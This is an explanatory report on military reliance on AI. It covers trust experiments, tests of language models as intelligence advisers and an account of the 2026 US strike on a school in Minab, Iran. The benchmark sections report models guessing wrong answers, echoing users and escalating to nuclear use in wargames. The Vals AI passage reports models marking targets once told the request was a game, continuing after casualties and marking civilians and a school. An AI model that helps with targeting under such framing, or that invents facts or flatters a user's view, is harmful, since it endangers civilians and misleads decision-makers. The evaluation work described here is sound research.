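Lushenko also worked with the philosopher Robert Sparrow to survey cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how commanders should use and supervise it.

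These attitudes do not reliably predict behaviour. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve AI weapons they do not trust. An officer may doubt a system and still use it because a superior expects it or the alternative is slower, yet would be classed as cautious in a survey that measured only trust.

### Why a reliable system can hide its errors

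People may check a machine less when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because each check takes time and almost always shows that the machine was right. *The Development of Overtrust* uses a scenario in which checking means giving something up. A robot feeds a cat while the cat's owner is on holiday, and the owner has to miss a jungle trip to phone and check on the cat. The robot fails after a run of successful feedings.

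Armies can still be much safer with more accurate software, even if analysts check it less carefully. Suppose a system makes ten errors in every 100 outputs and an analyst catches half of them, so five get through. A better system makes only one error per 100, but the analyst has come to trust it and catches only one error in ten, so an average of 0.9 get through. If an opponent then finds a disguise that causes ten errors per 100, nine get through, nearly twice as many as with the old system. An adversary therefore gains most by waiting to attack until users have stopped checking.

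Feedback could correct misplaced trust in a machine. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which participants learned the true answer after each decision, such as whether a factory item was faulty, and notes that people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. But targeting staff may not learn what was in a building for months, if at all.

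### Explanations, confidence scores and time pressure

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap between strikes proposed by software and those proposed by officers. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. This is encouraging if the software is right, but an explanation can make an error more convincing if the data are false. For example, software that marked the plywood launchers could accurately report that it had found three objects of the right length with launch tubes at the right angle, even though the objects were decoys.

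Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, or showing the answer only on request. Measures of this kind reduced excessive trust in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but the participants were planning healthy meals, not making military or government decisions.

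Confidence displays may affect trust less than the examples people see first. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed 25 answers from a simulated image classifier and then judged its later answers. The seven displays tested ranged from no information about the classifier's certainty to a number, bar charts and detailed plots. Participants first saw confident answers, uncertain ones or a mixture, in varying order. Those who had seen only confident answers later changed fewer of the classifier's labels and trusted it more. The choice of examples seemed to influence trust more than the display did, though the two interacted. The study measured agreement and trust, so it isn't clear which display would help people catch the most errors. But the result is a reason to be wary of demonstrations, because a supplier who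 shows a system only on easy images could lead people to trust it more than they should.

These experiments provide little direct evidence about time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched about 3.4 percentage points more often. Those rounds gave people seven seconds instead of ten, showed only part of the aircraft, and always came last, so the increase could be due to haste, poor visibility or tiredness. By contrast, several of the Australian trainees complained that the videos were too slow to feel urgent.

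### Training against the pace of war

On an optimistic reading, this evidence shows that suitable education teaches people when to rely on AI. The cadets' low error rate supports this, as does the finding that people with more background in AI used its advice better. The Israeli result also suggests that military personnel don't defer to software automatically.

On a pessimistic reading, these tasks lack the speed and volume of war. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. A reviewer might examine the first few carefully and the fortieth hardly at all. Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that the damage can happen earlier, because the software determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. The experiments on aircraft, drone strikes and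 gunners could not detect this, since each asked participants to decide on one case at a time. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that training may also be of little use if staff are under standing orders to accept the machine's output.

Field reports on how people act on AI output are inconclusive. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of Israeli operators reviewing Lavender's suggestions for only seconds were probably wrong. They think the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept better explains the system's use.

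An experiment that varied both training and workload could decide between the two readings. Researchers would randomly assign serving analysts to AI training or ordinary refresher training, then have them review target files on a realistic replica of the system for full shifts over two weeks. Some would get five files a day and others 50. The software would be right 98% of the time, and its errors would include mistaking decoys for targets, relying on outdated records and failing to mark civilians. Reviewers could open the underlying evidence, but doing so would take time. The researchers would count both the wrong targets that reviewers approved and the correct assessments they rejected. A control group would do the same work without AI.

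If training calibrates trust, the trained analysts should make fewer of both errors and keep most of that advantage at 50 files a day. If the pessimists are right, the advantage should shrink or disappear as the daily number of files rises. The experiment would have to be large because good software makes few errors. An analyst who reviewed 50 files a day for ten working days would see only about ten errors, and one who reviewed five a day would see about one.

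## Tests of language models as intelligence analysts and advisers

In most experiments on human reliance, the machine gave people a label or a short opinion. A language model gives them paragraphs, which are easier to read too much into. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of three documents about the grain warehouse: yesterday's drone report of three possible launchers, the ten-year-old record that lists an ammunition store, and a social media post by a driver who collects grain there. The model writes, "Three launchers are positioned at an ammunition depot." Each part of the sentence has a source. But it omits the word "possible", the age of the record and the driver's post, and a reader can't tell from the wording that anything is missing.

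*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence whether or not the answer was right. Analysts can check an answer by reading the sources, but this uses up the time the model saved. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model took about 11 minutes to assess 37,000 words of simulated social media posts. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read them.

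Fluent writing can make it hard to notice when a language model invents a fact, expresses more confidence than its accuracy justifies, echoes the user's opinion, or changes its answer when someone rewords or repeats the question. Fixing one of these faults does not fix the others. For example, a model that answers consistently can still give the same false answer every time.

### Invented facts

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, tests how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer any of them. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer.

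In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October figures, from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and declined the rest of the time. This does not mean that 59% of its answers were false, as two hypothetical models show:

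| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 14 |
| No answer | 8 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% (12 of 20) | 20% (14 of 70) |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 13% (12 of 92) | 32% (14 of 44) |

Model B has a much lower hallucination rate, but an answer from it is more than twice as likely to be wrong. An analyst therefore needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis's current results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

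Developers seem able to reduce guessing a great deal. In late 2025, The Decoder reported a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro; a year later, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes guessing partly to scoreboards that rank models by accuracy alone, since a guess may earn a point and an admission of ignorance never does. When two OpenAI models were given the same test, one declined to answer 52% of the questions and the other 1%. An agency that bought the model at the top of an accuracy table could get one that rarely admits ignorance.

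*AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures only what a model can recall, since it gives the model no documents or search tools. Intelligence software usually looks things up. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to that work from 415 public reports on subjects such as armed conflict and sanctions. They had a mid-sized open model write 5,525 questions and answer them strictly from the passages that a search returned. A second model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, giving 69% the top mark for faithfulness to the passages and 8% the lowest.

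Those percentages are rough because people disagree about what a passage supports. When three expert analysts graded the same 100 items, all three gave the same mark for faithfulness on only 58% of them.

Each of the 15 search systems tested ranked the right report among its top ten results for at least 93% of the questions. But six open models had difficulty writing good answers even when the researchers gave them the right passages. They struggled especially with questions that called for inference or an assessment of risk, which commanders often ask.

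A summary can also lose sources when a model refuses to process them. Commercial AI services often refused the project's geopolitical and humanitarian material, so Solopova and colleagues ran a model on their own hardware. They write that the refusals would otherwise have silently biased the collection towards "safe" documents. An analyst might never notice that the software had skipped reports of atrocities.

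Cyber threat analysis shows a similar gap between finding material and drawing conclusions from it. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on the steps of a real analyst's job, from picking out relevant articles to following up leads and drafting a report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, reports that the models sorted articles adequately and did worse at each later step. None could work out who was behind a complex attack to a standard that analysts would accept. Some of the models were of GPT-4's class, which is now old, and current ones may do much better.

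An answer can also be right without good evidence. Anthropic asked six models to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. For 135 of these users, at least one model gave a location within a kilometre of their home. Anthropic judged that 23 of the 135 had been located mostly by luck, because the model had worked out the metropolitan area and named a city centre that the user happened to live near. On a map, these guesses look the same as locations found from a street name.

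Even a model that locates photographs very well can be too imprecise for targeting. Mythos Preview's median error in locating 6,000 photographs was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best players of the geography game GeoGuessr on a similar task. But the model placed only 23.7% of the photographs within a kilometre, and an error of fifty metres can lead to a strike on the wrong building.

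### What a model means by "likely"

Intelligence reports express doubt in words such as "likely" and "possible", which people understand differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or read "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but tended to give higher numbers. For "possible", their average was about 51%, against 37% for people. The models therefore interpret the words roughly as people do, but whether they use them accurately depends on how often the statements they call "likely" turn out to be true.

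Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, answer science questions and include an expression of confidence. They then calculated which value for each expression best predicted whether the answer was right, and compared these values with the ones people give.

| Expression | Value people give | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers |
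|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

By this measure, an answer that began "I think" deserved more trust than one that GPT-4o called "very likely". The value of zero for "likely" is hard to take literally, since it would mean that answers described that way were always wrong. Duan and colleagues used only 300 training questions from each set, so the values for rarer expressions may be based on few examples.

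In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, reading the model's hedges as a person would helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where this did worse than chance. GPT-4o is an old model, and these results may not hold for its successors. An agency would have to repeat the measurements for each model it uses, preferably on its own kind of question.

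Asking a model for a percentage does not necessarily help. Petridis and colleagues cite Tanneru and colleagues, who found that models nearly always stated a confidence close to the maximum, whether they were right or wrong. They also cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher number to the same expression of uncertainty when it accompanies a statement they already treat as true. Suppose an informant writes that a warehouse is "likely" still in military use, and a model converts this to a percentage for a database. The number may then partly reflect the model's training data, although it appears in the database as the informant's estimate alone.

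### Agreement with the user

Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the ways military decision support could fail. Their example is a system that plays down expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They give no figures for how often this happens.

Researchers could easily test whether a commander's stated belief changes a model's answer. They could ask the model what a building is used for, then repeat the question twice, once adding that the commander believes it is a depot and once adding that the commander believes it is a farm store. The evidence would stay the same, so any change in the answer would come from the stated belief.

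*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest public test of models on nuclear policy. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios. Every scenario on arms control and on whether to build nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion. The test had no versions of these scenarios without the opinion, so the results can't show whether it swayed the models.

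The crisis escalation scenarios did have a plain version for comparison. Another version added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. For three of the eight models, this increased the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use by between 4 and 8 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence of sycophancy, because the added sentences described a situation and not the user's opinion.

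If the fault is common in military tools, it would worsen confirmation bias. An officer who already suspects that a warehouse is a depot would get a summary that supports this suspicion, and might treat it as independent confirmation.

### The same question asked again

Jensen and colleagues varied the country and the framing sentences in their 151 scenarios to make 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

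The researchers shuffled the answer options each time, but the models showed only a weak preference for any position in these scenarios, so most of the variation probably came from the randomness in how models generate text. Engineers can reduce this randomness until the model gives nearly the same answer every time. But this would only hide the problem, because users would no longer see how close the model was to recommending something else.

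Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that wording also affects a model's advice. Shrivastava and colleagues found in earlier crisis simulations that rewording a prompt could change a model's decision. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English. Two officers who describe the same crisis differently may therefore get different advice, and they won't know unless they compare the answers.

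A model that gives consistent advice may still give bad advice. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

### Wargames

Overall, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31%) and least often when advising the United States (10%). The difference isn't necessarily bias, since some states rely more on nuclear threats than others.

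A wargame earlier in 2026 produced far more nuclear use. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions ranked from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
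|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The escalation ladder included eight ways to make concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 did not use tactical nuclear weapons in about a third of its games, so Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) overstates the results when it says all the models used them in nearly all simulations. The paper's figure of 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.

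GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues but used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. The length of the games explains part of the gap. They averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 27% over a game. The rest must come from other differences in design. Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent that also escalated, and 12 of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

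Language models also escalated in earlier wargames. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations, and most of the models escalated suddenly and without a clear pattern. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players for comparison, so their results can't show whether people would have escalated less.

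The large gap between GPT-5.2's two results supports the common objection that the designer's prompts determine much of what a model does in these experiments. A simulated choice therefore doesn't predict what will happen when staff officers use the same model for advice. Multiple-choice answers add to the problem. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers and 39% of the others. Officers can also ask follow-up questions or ignore the advice, which no one could do in these simulations.

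Axios quotes Payne as replying that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already shape the discussions of human strategists. That influence is a good reason to study them, though it doesn't make the percentages more realistic. A better answer to the objection is that dependence on prompts is itself a danger in an adviser. Officers write prompts too, often with a real deadline, and they may not realise that mentioning it could change the advice. Although the percentages are poor forecasts of real nuclear use, how much they change with the prompt is good evidence against relying on a single answer.

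### Commercial models that mark targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether commercial models would help find targets to attack. The company, which evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

In one exercise, the models marked targets in pictures from simulated attack and observation drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In another, they reported whether people were visible at a series of locations. Each time a model reported people, a strike followed, and the model then saw a picture of the result. The last exercise used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

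Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when the researchers said it was for a game. No automatic filter blocked any request. Most models continued after the images showed casualties. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the picture seemed to show casualties and added, "that's fine, just report". The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and many marked the Minab school.

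The study measured the models' willingness to help with targeting, and Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. The study's examples show that models can mark people and places that no one may lawfully attack, but calculating an error rate would also require counting the civilians they did not mark and the soldiers they marked correctly. Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated, and models may do better or worse on real footage.

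A model's willingness to comply matters most if the concern is an armed group that buys access to a commercial model. An army that has ordered a targeting tool wants it to comply, and needs to know how often it is right. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) proposed measures closer to that need, such as how often models in simulated conflicts choose civilian targets. But the models were acting as commanders, so the study tested their choice of targets more than their ability to recognise a target in a picture.

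Vals AI found that models typically refuse to decide on a strike themselves. This is only limited reassurance, because the same models supplied the information on which someone else could base the decision. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey and a co-author who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team make a similar criticism of AI companies' "red lines" in *Testing the Limits* (2026). They argue that these limits focus on fully autonomous weapons and so draw attention away from tools that help people select and validate targets.

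### Public tests and classified tools

Public benchmarks can reveal faults in a model and allow a fair comparison between models on the same questions. If a model guesses half the time when it can't answer correctly, a buyer has good reason to check for guessing in any tool built on it. Public tests can also show how quickly results go out of date, as with the fall in Gemini's hallucination rate.

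Public tests of language models cannot show how often a tool on a classified network makes errors. The military version may be a different release, with different instructions and fewer refusals, and it searches documents that outsiders have never seen. Good secret reports could lead it to invent fewer facts than the public model does, but forged or stale ones could make it wrong more often, even if it summarises them faithfully. Public test scores do not show which effect is larger.

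Chen and colleagues point out that analysts rarely receive their work as multiple-choice questions. A high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model's ten-page summary would mention the one report that contradicts the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calls for benchmarks that measure what they claim to measure, and for monitoring after a system enters service. For an intelligence tool, this would mean testing the installed version on old cases in which the agency has since learned the truth. These cases are a biased sample, because an agency is more likely to learn what was in a building it later captured than in one it bombed.

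## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 100 children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. According to US officials, the military's targeting data still described the building as a military site. Outsiders learned within days of the strike that it had been a school.

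Anyone can use satellite images, videos and the school's own website to check what the building was and, to a large extent, who hit it. But almost everything known about what went wrong inside the US targeting system comes from anonymous officials.

### From naval building to school

The school's site was once part of the base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and says that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. It isn't clear exactly when the school opened. The Post adds that the school may still have had links to the IRGC's navy,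 although experts told the paper that its location did not make it a legitimate target.

Analysts could have found the school online, without satellite imagery. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how visible it was on the internet. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

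### The note that never reached the database

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least one US analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

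Officials disagree about how the entry described the building. The Los Angeles Times reported that it described a naval facility. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area and was not sure whether the military had confused the two. Some of these people have probably never seen the record, which remains secret. According to the New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed the building to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, with a code that marked it as a military target. Centcom officers then used the DIA's outdated data to work out the coordinates for the strike.

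The images used were reportedly seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years by then, so the images could have revealed the school. The more serious problem was the label, which dated from before the building became a school. Someone who sees a building already marked as naval has little reason to look for a playground, and Albergotti notes that the change was hard to spot without comparing newer photographs with older ones. Such images did not justify concluding that the navy still used the building.

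Each site in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff, who could have been overwhelmed by the volume of targets. Iran's navy had also not been a high priority for the DIA. AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment': Officials say Trump relied on false intel* quotes a former senior defence official who told the Guardian that, after a site enters the database, nobody may review it again until the military considers a strike. A neglected entry may therefore get its first review in years just before a war, when thousands of others also need reviewing.

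### MIDB and its delayed successor

The target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA runs. The Decoder dates it to the 1980s, while a DIA official dates it to the 1990s. In November 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* that MIDB relied heavily on manual updates, couldn't store all the information that forces needed, and contained no publicly available information. Only certain defence organisations could update records in a given field. Hundreds of other military tools drew on MIDB, but the DIA planned no significant upgrades because it was building a replacement.

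An error in such a database can spread widely. In SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*, Kathy Bukolt, who leads the replacement programme, describes an error in one data source that had carried over into hundreds of records. She could not say how or when it got there.

GAO recommended only that the DIA plan how to consult the future users of the new system, and did not warn that the target list was out of date. The DIA issued the plan in June 2021, almost five years before the strike. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented, although the military still depended on MIDB.

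The DIA began work on the replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018. In November 2023 the DIA's director expected MARS to be fully operational in 2025 (ClearanceJobs, 2023). By October 2024 the date had slipped to 2026, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). The Decoder, writing after the strike, describes the transition as years behind schedule.

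MARS might have helped, because its designers want it to take in public information, which could include a school's website, and to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update a record. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 might then have corrected the entry directly. But GAO found it unclear how the DIA would check so many people's edits in good time, and an open system also gives an intruder more accounts through which to plant a false record. MARS would also need to receive analysts' notes, and according to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database.

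### Warnings and optional vetting

The targeting software warned its users that the data were old, according to CNN's sources. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Three people told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

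These articles all rely on CNN's three sources, so they amount to one piece of evidence. One source said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but the finding never reached the database. This matches the Los Angeles Times account of the 2019 note, but both newsrooms may have spoken to the same official.

Even if the account is right, a commander might understandably dismiss such an alert, because it shows only that a record is old, and an old record may still be correct. If 2% of sites change use each year, as in the earlier calculation, about 87 of every 100 alerts on seven-year-old records would concern entries that are still correct. The other 13 would concern sites that have changed use, any of which could now be a school.

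Target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is meant to find those 13, but The Decoder reports that it is optional. Under US doctrine, the commander decides whether to strike, must distinguish military objects from civilian ones, and so is responsible for the result, but the doctrine seems to leave this check to the commander's judgement. The Post writes that all targets require human vetting and approval, but it appears to use "vetting" more broadly. In the process it describes, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. A lawyer reviewing a file that lists a site as a naval facility could correctly find that a naval facility is a lawful target, even if no one had checked whether the file was accurate.

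Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it ordered the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Staff had other chances to catch the error. When the DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Reviewers also look over each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare satellite images if they notice something odd, according to Albergotti's sources, but a reviewer who trusted the label might not have noticed anything.

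### The strike and its victims

The school was one of the more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours. The provincial governor told an Iranian news agency that the strike took place at about 10:45 am, roughly an hour after the war began. A father who survived told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He spoke in the presence of a media organisation with government ties. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows no damage, which is consistent with both times. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles hit the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there.

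Public evidence strongly suggests that the missiles were American. A video that the New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. A map of US strikes that the Pentagon showed on 4 March has a mark at Minab's location. The missile fragments that Iranian state television displayed are weaker evidence. They look like parts of a Tomahawk, but CNN could not confirm where they came from (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*).

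Counts of the dead vary. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026), a Reuters report, gives an early figure from Iran's ambassador in Geneva. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives a later count from the prosecutor in Minab and Bloomberg's own count. The conflict research group Airwars has documented the names and ages of the dead from public information, as it explains in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

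| Who gave the figure | Children killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March (Ali and Stewart) | 150 | Not given |
| Iranian officials, March (New York Times) | Most of the total | At least 175 |
| Just Security | Not given | At least 165 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April (DeCamp) | 120 | 156 |
| Iranian state media (Cohen) | 168 | 182 |
| Bloomberg (DeCamp) | 123 | Not given |
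| Airwars | More than 100 | Not given |

The prosecutor's count is probably the best. It is lower than the other Iranian figures, and Iran had no obvious reason to understate its losses. It also includes a breakdown of the victims: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Most of the children in that count were boys, so the usual description of a "girls' school" is incomplete.

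### An investigation that remains unpublished

The US military seems to have worked out quickly what had happened. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. Within a week, according to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The next day the New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had also found the United States responsible and blamed outdated data.

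An officer from outside Centcom submitted a report in April, and Centcom has held it since. In May a US commander told Congress that the inquiry had been "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Satellite images show that the school and the base were once part of a single compound, but that walls had separated them for about ten years. In July Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

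By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike and said leaders were in "damage control". A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The sources also said Centcom had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets could not learn from the mistake.

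President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, then said he would accept the inquiry's result. In July he suggested that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated", but offered no evidence. Because fake images exist, people can dismiss real ones by claiming they are fake too.

According to DeCamp, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Pentagon staff the report would not come out before the 3 November elections. The inquiry had reportedly been nearly complete for months. By early December there was still no news of the report's release.

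### The dispute over AI's part

People suspected AI from the start because Maven had a large role in the campaign. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance.

In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other data tools, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed analysts for missing the changes in satellite images and either overlooking public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance from lists compiled over decades. They said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, since an ordinary internet search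 could have found the school.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI mistook a school for a military building. The military label almost certainly came from the years before the conversion, and Project Maven began only in 2017. But it doesn't show what Maven did with the old record in 2026. The software may have attached coordinates to the entry and ranked it highly without checking whether it was still true. An officer who saw a ranked target on a modern display could easily have believed that someone had assessed it recently. Maven may also have contributed by making so many strikes possible. The pseudonymous blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, doubts that AI caused this mistake but allows that it may have enabled the rush to a thousand targets.

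In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof blames a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, rather than the software, and says cuts to the staff who worked to protect civilians made it worse. Soldiers made such mistakes long before Maven. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Crootof also expects AI to spread the effects of bad data faster and to make people overconfident. The software can therefore contribute to mistakes even when the process is to blame. A process that uses AI to propose targets faster without speeding up the checking is badly designed.

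In autumn 2026, Bloomberg's reporting described a larger role for AI. According to DeCamp's summary, the unreleased review found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI had contributed. This finding probably deserves more weight than the statements from March, because the investigators had had months to work. But the summary doesn't identify which software people relied on too much, or for what. Staff may have trusted Maven's ranking of targets too much, or assumed that software would detect if a building had changed. The first mistake would call for better training, and the second for a better change detector. The people talking to reporters may also have their own interests, since those who built or run Maven would prefer to blame analysts, and those who approved the strike might prefer to blame Maven.

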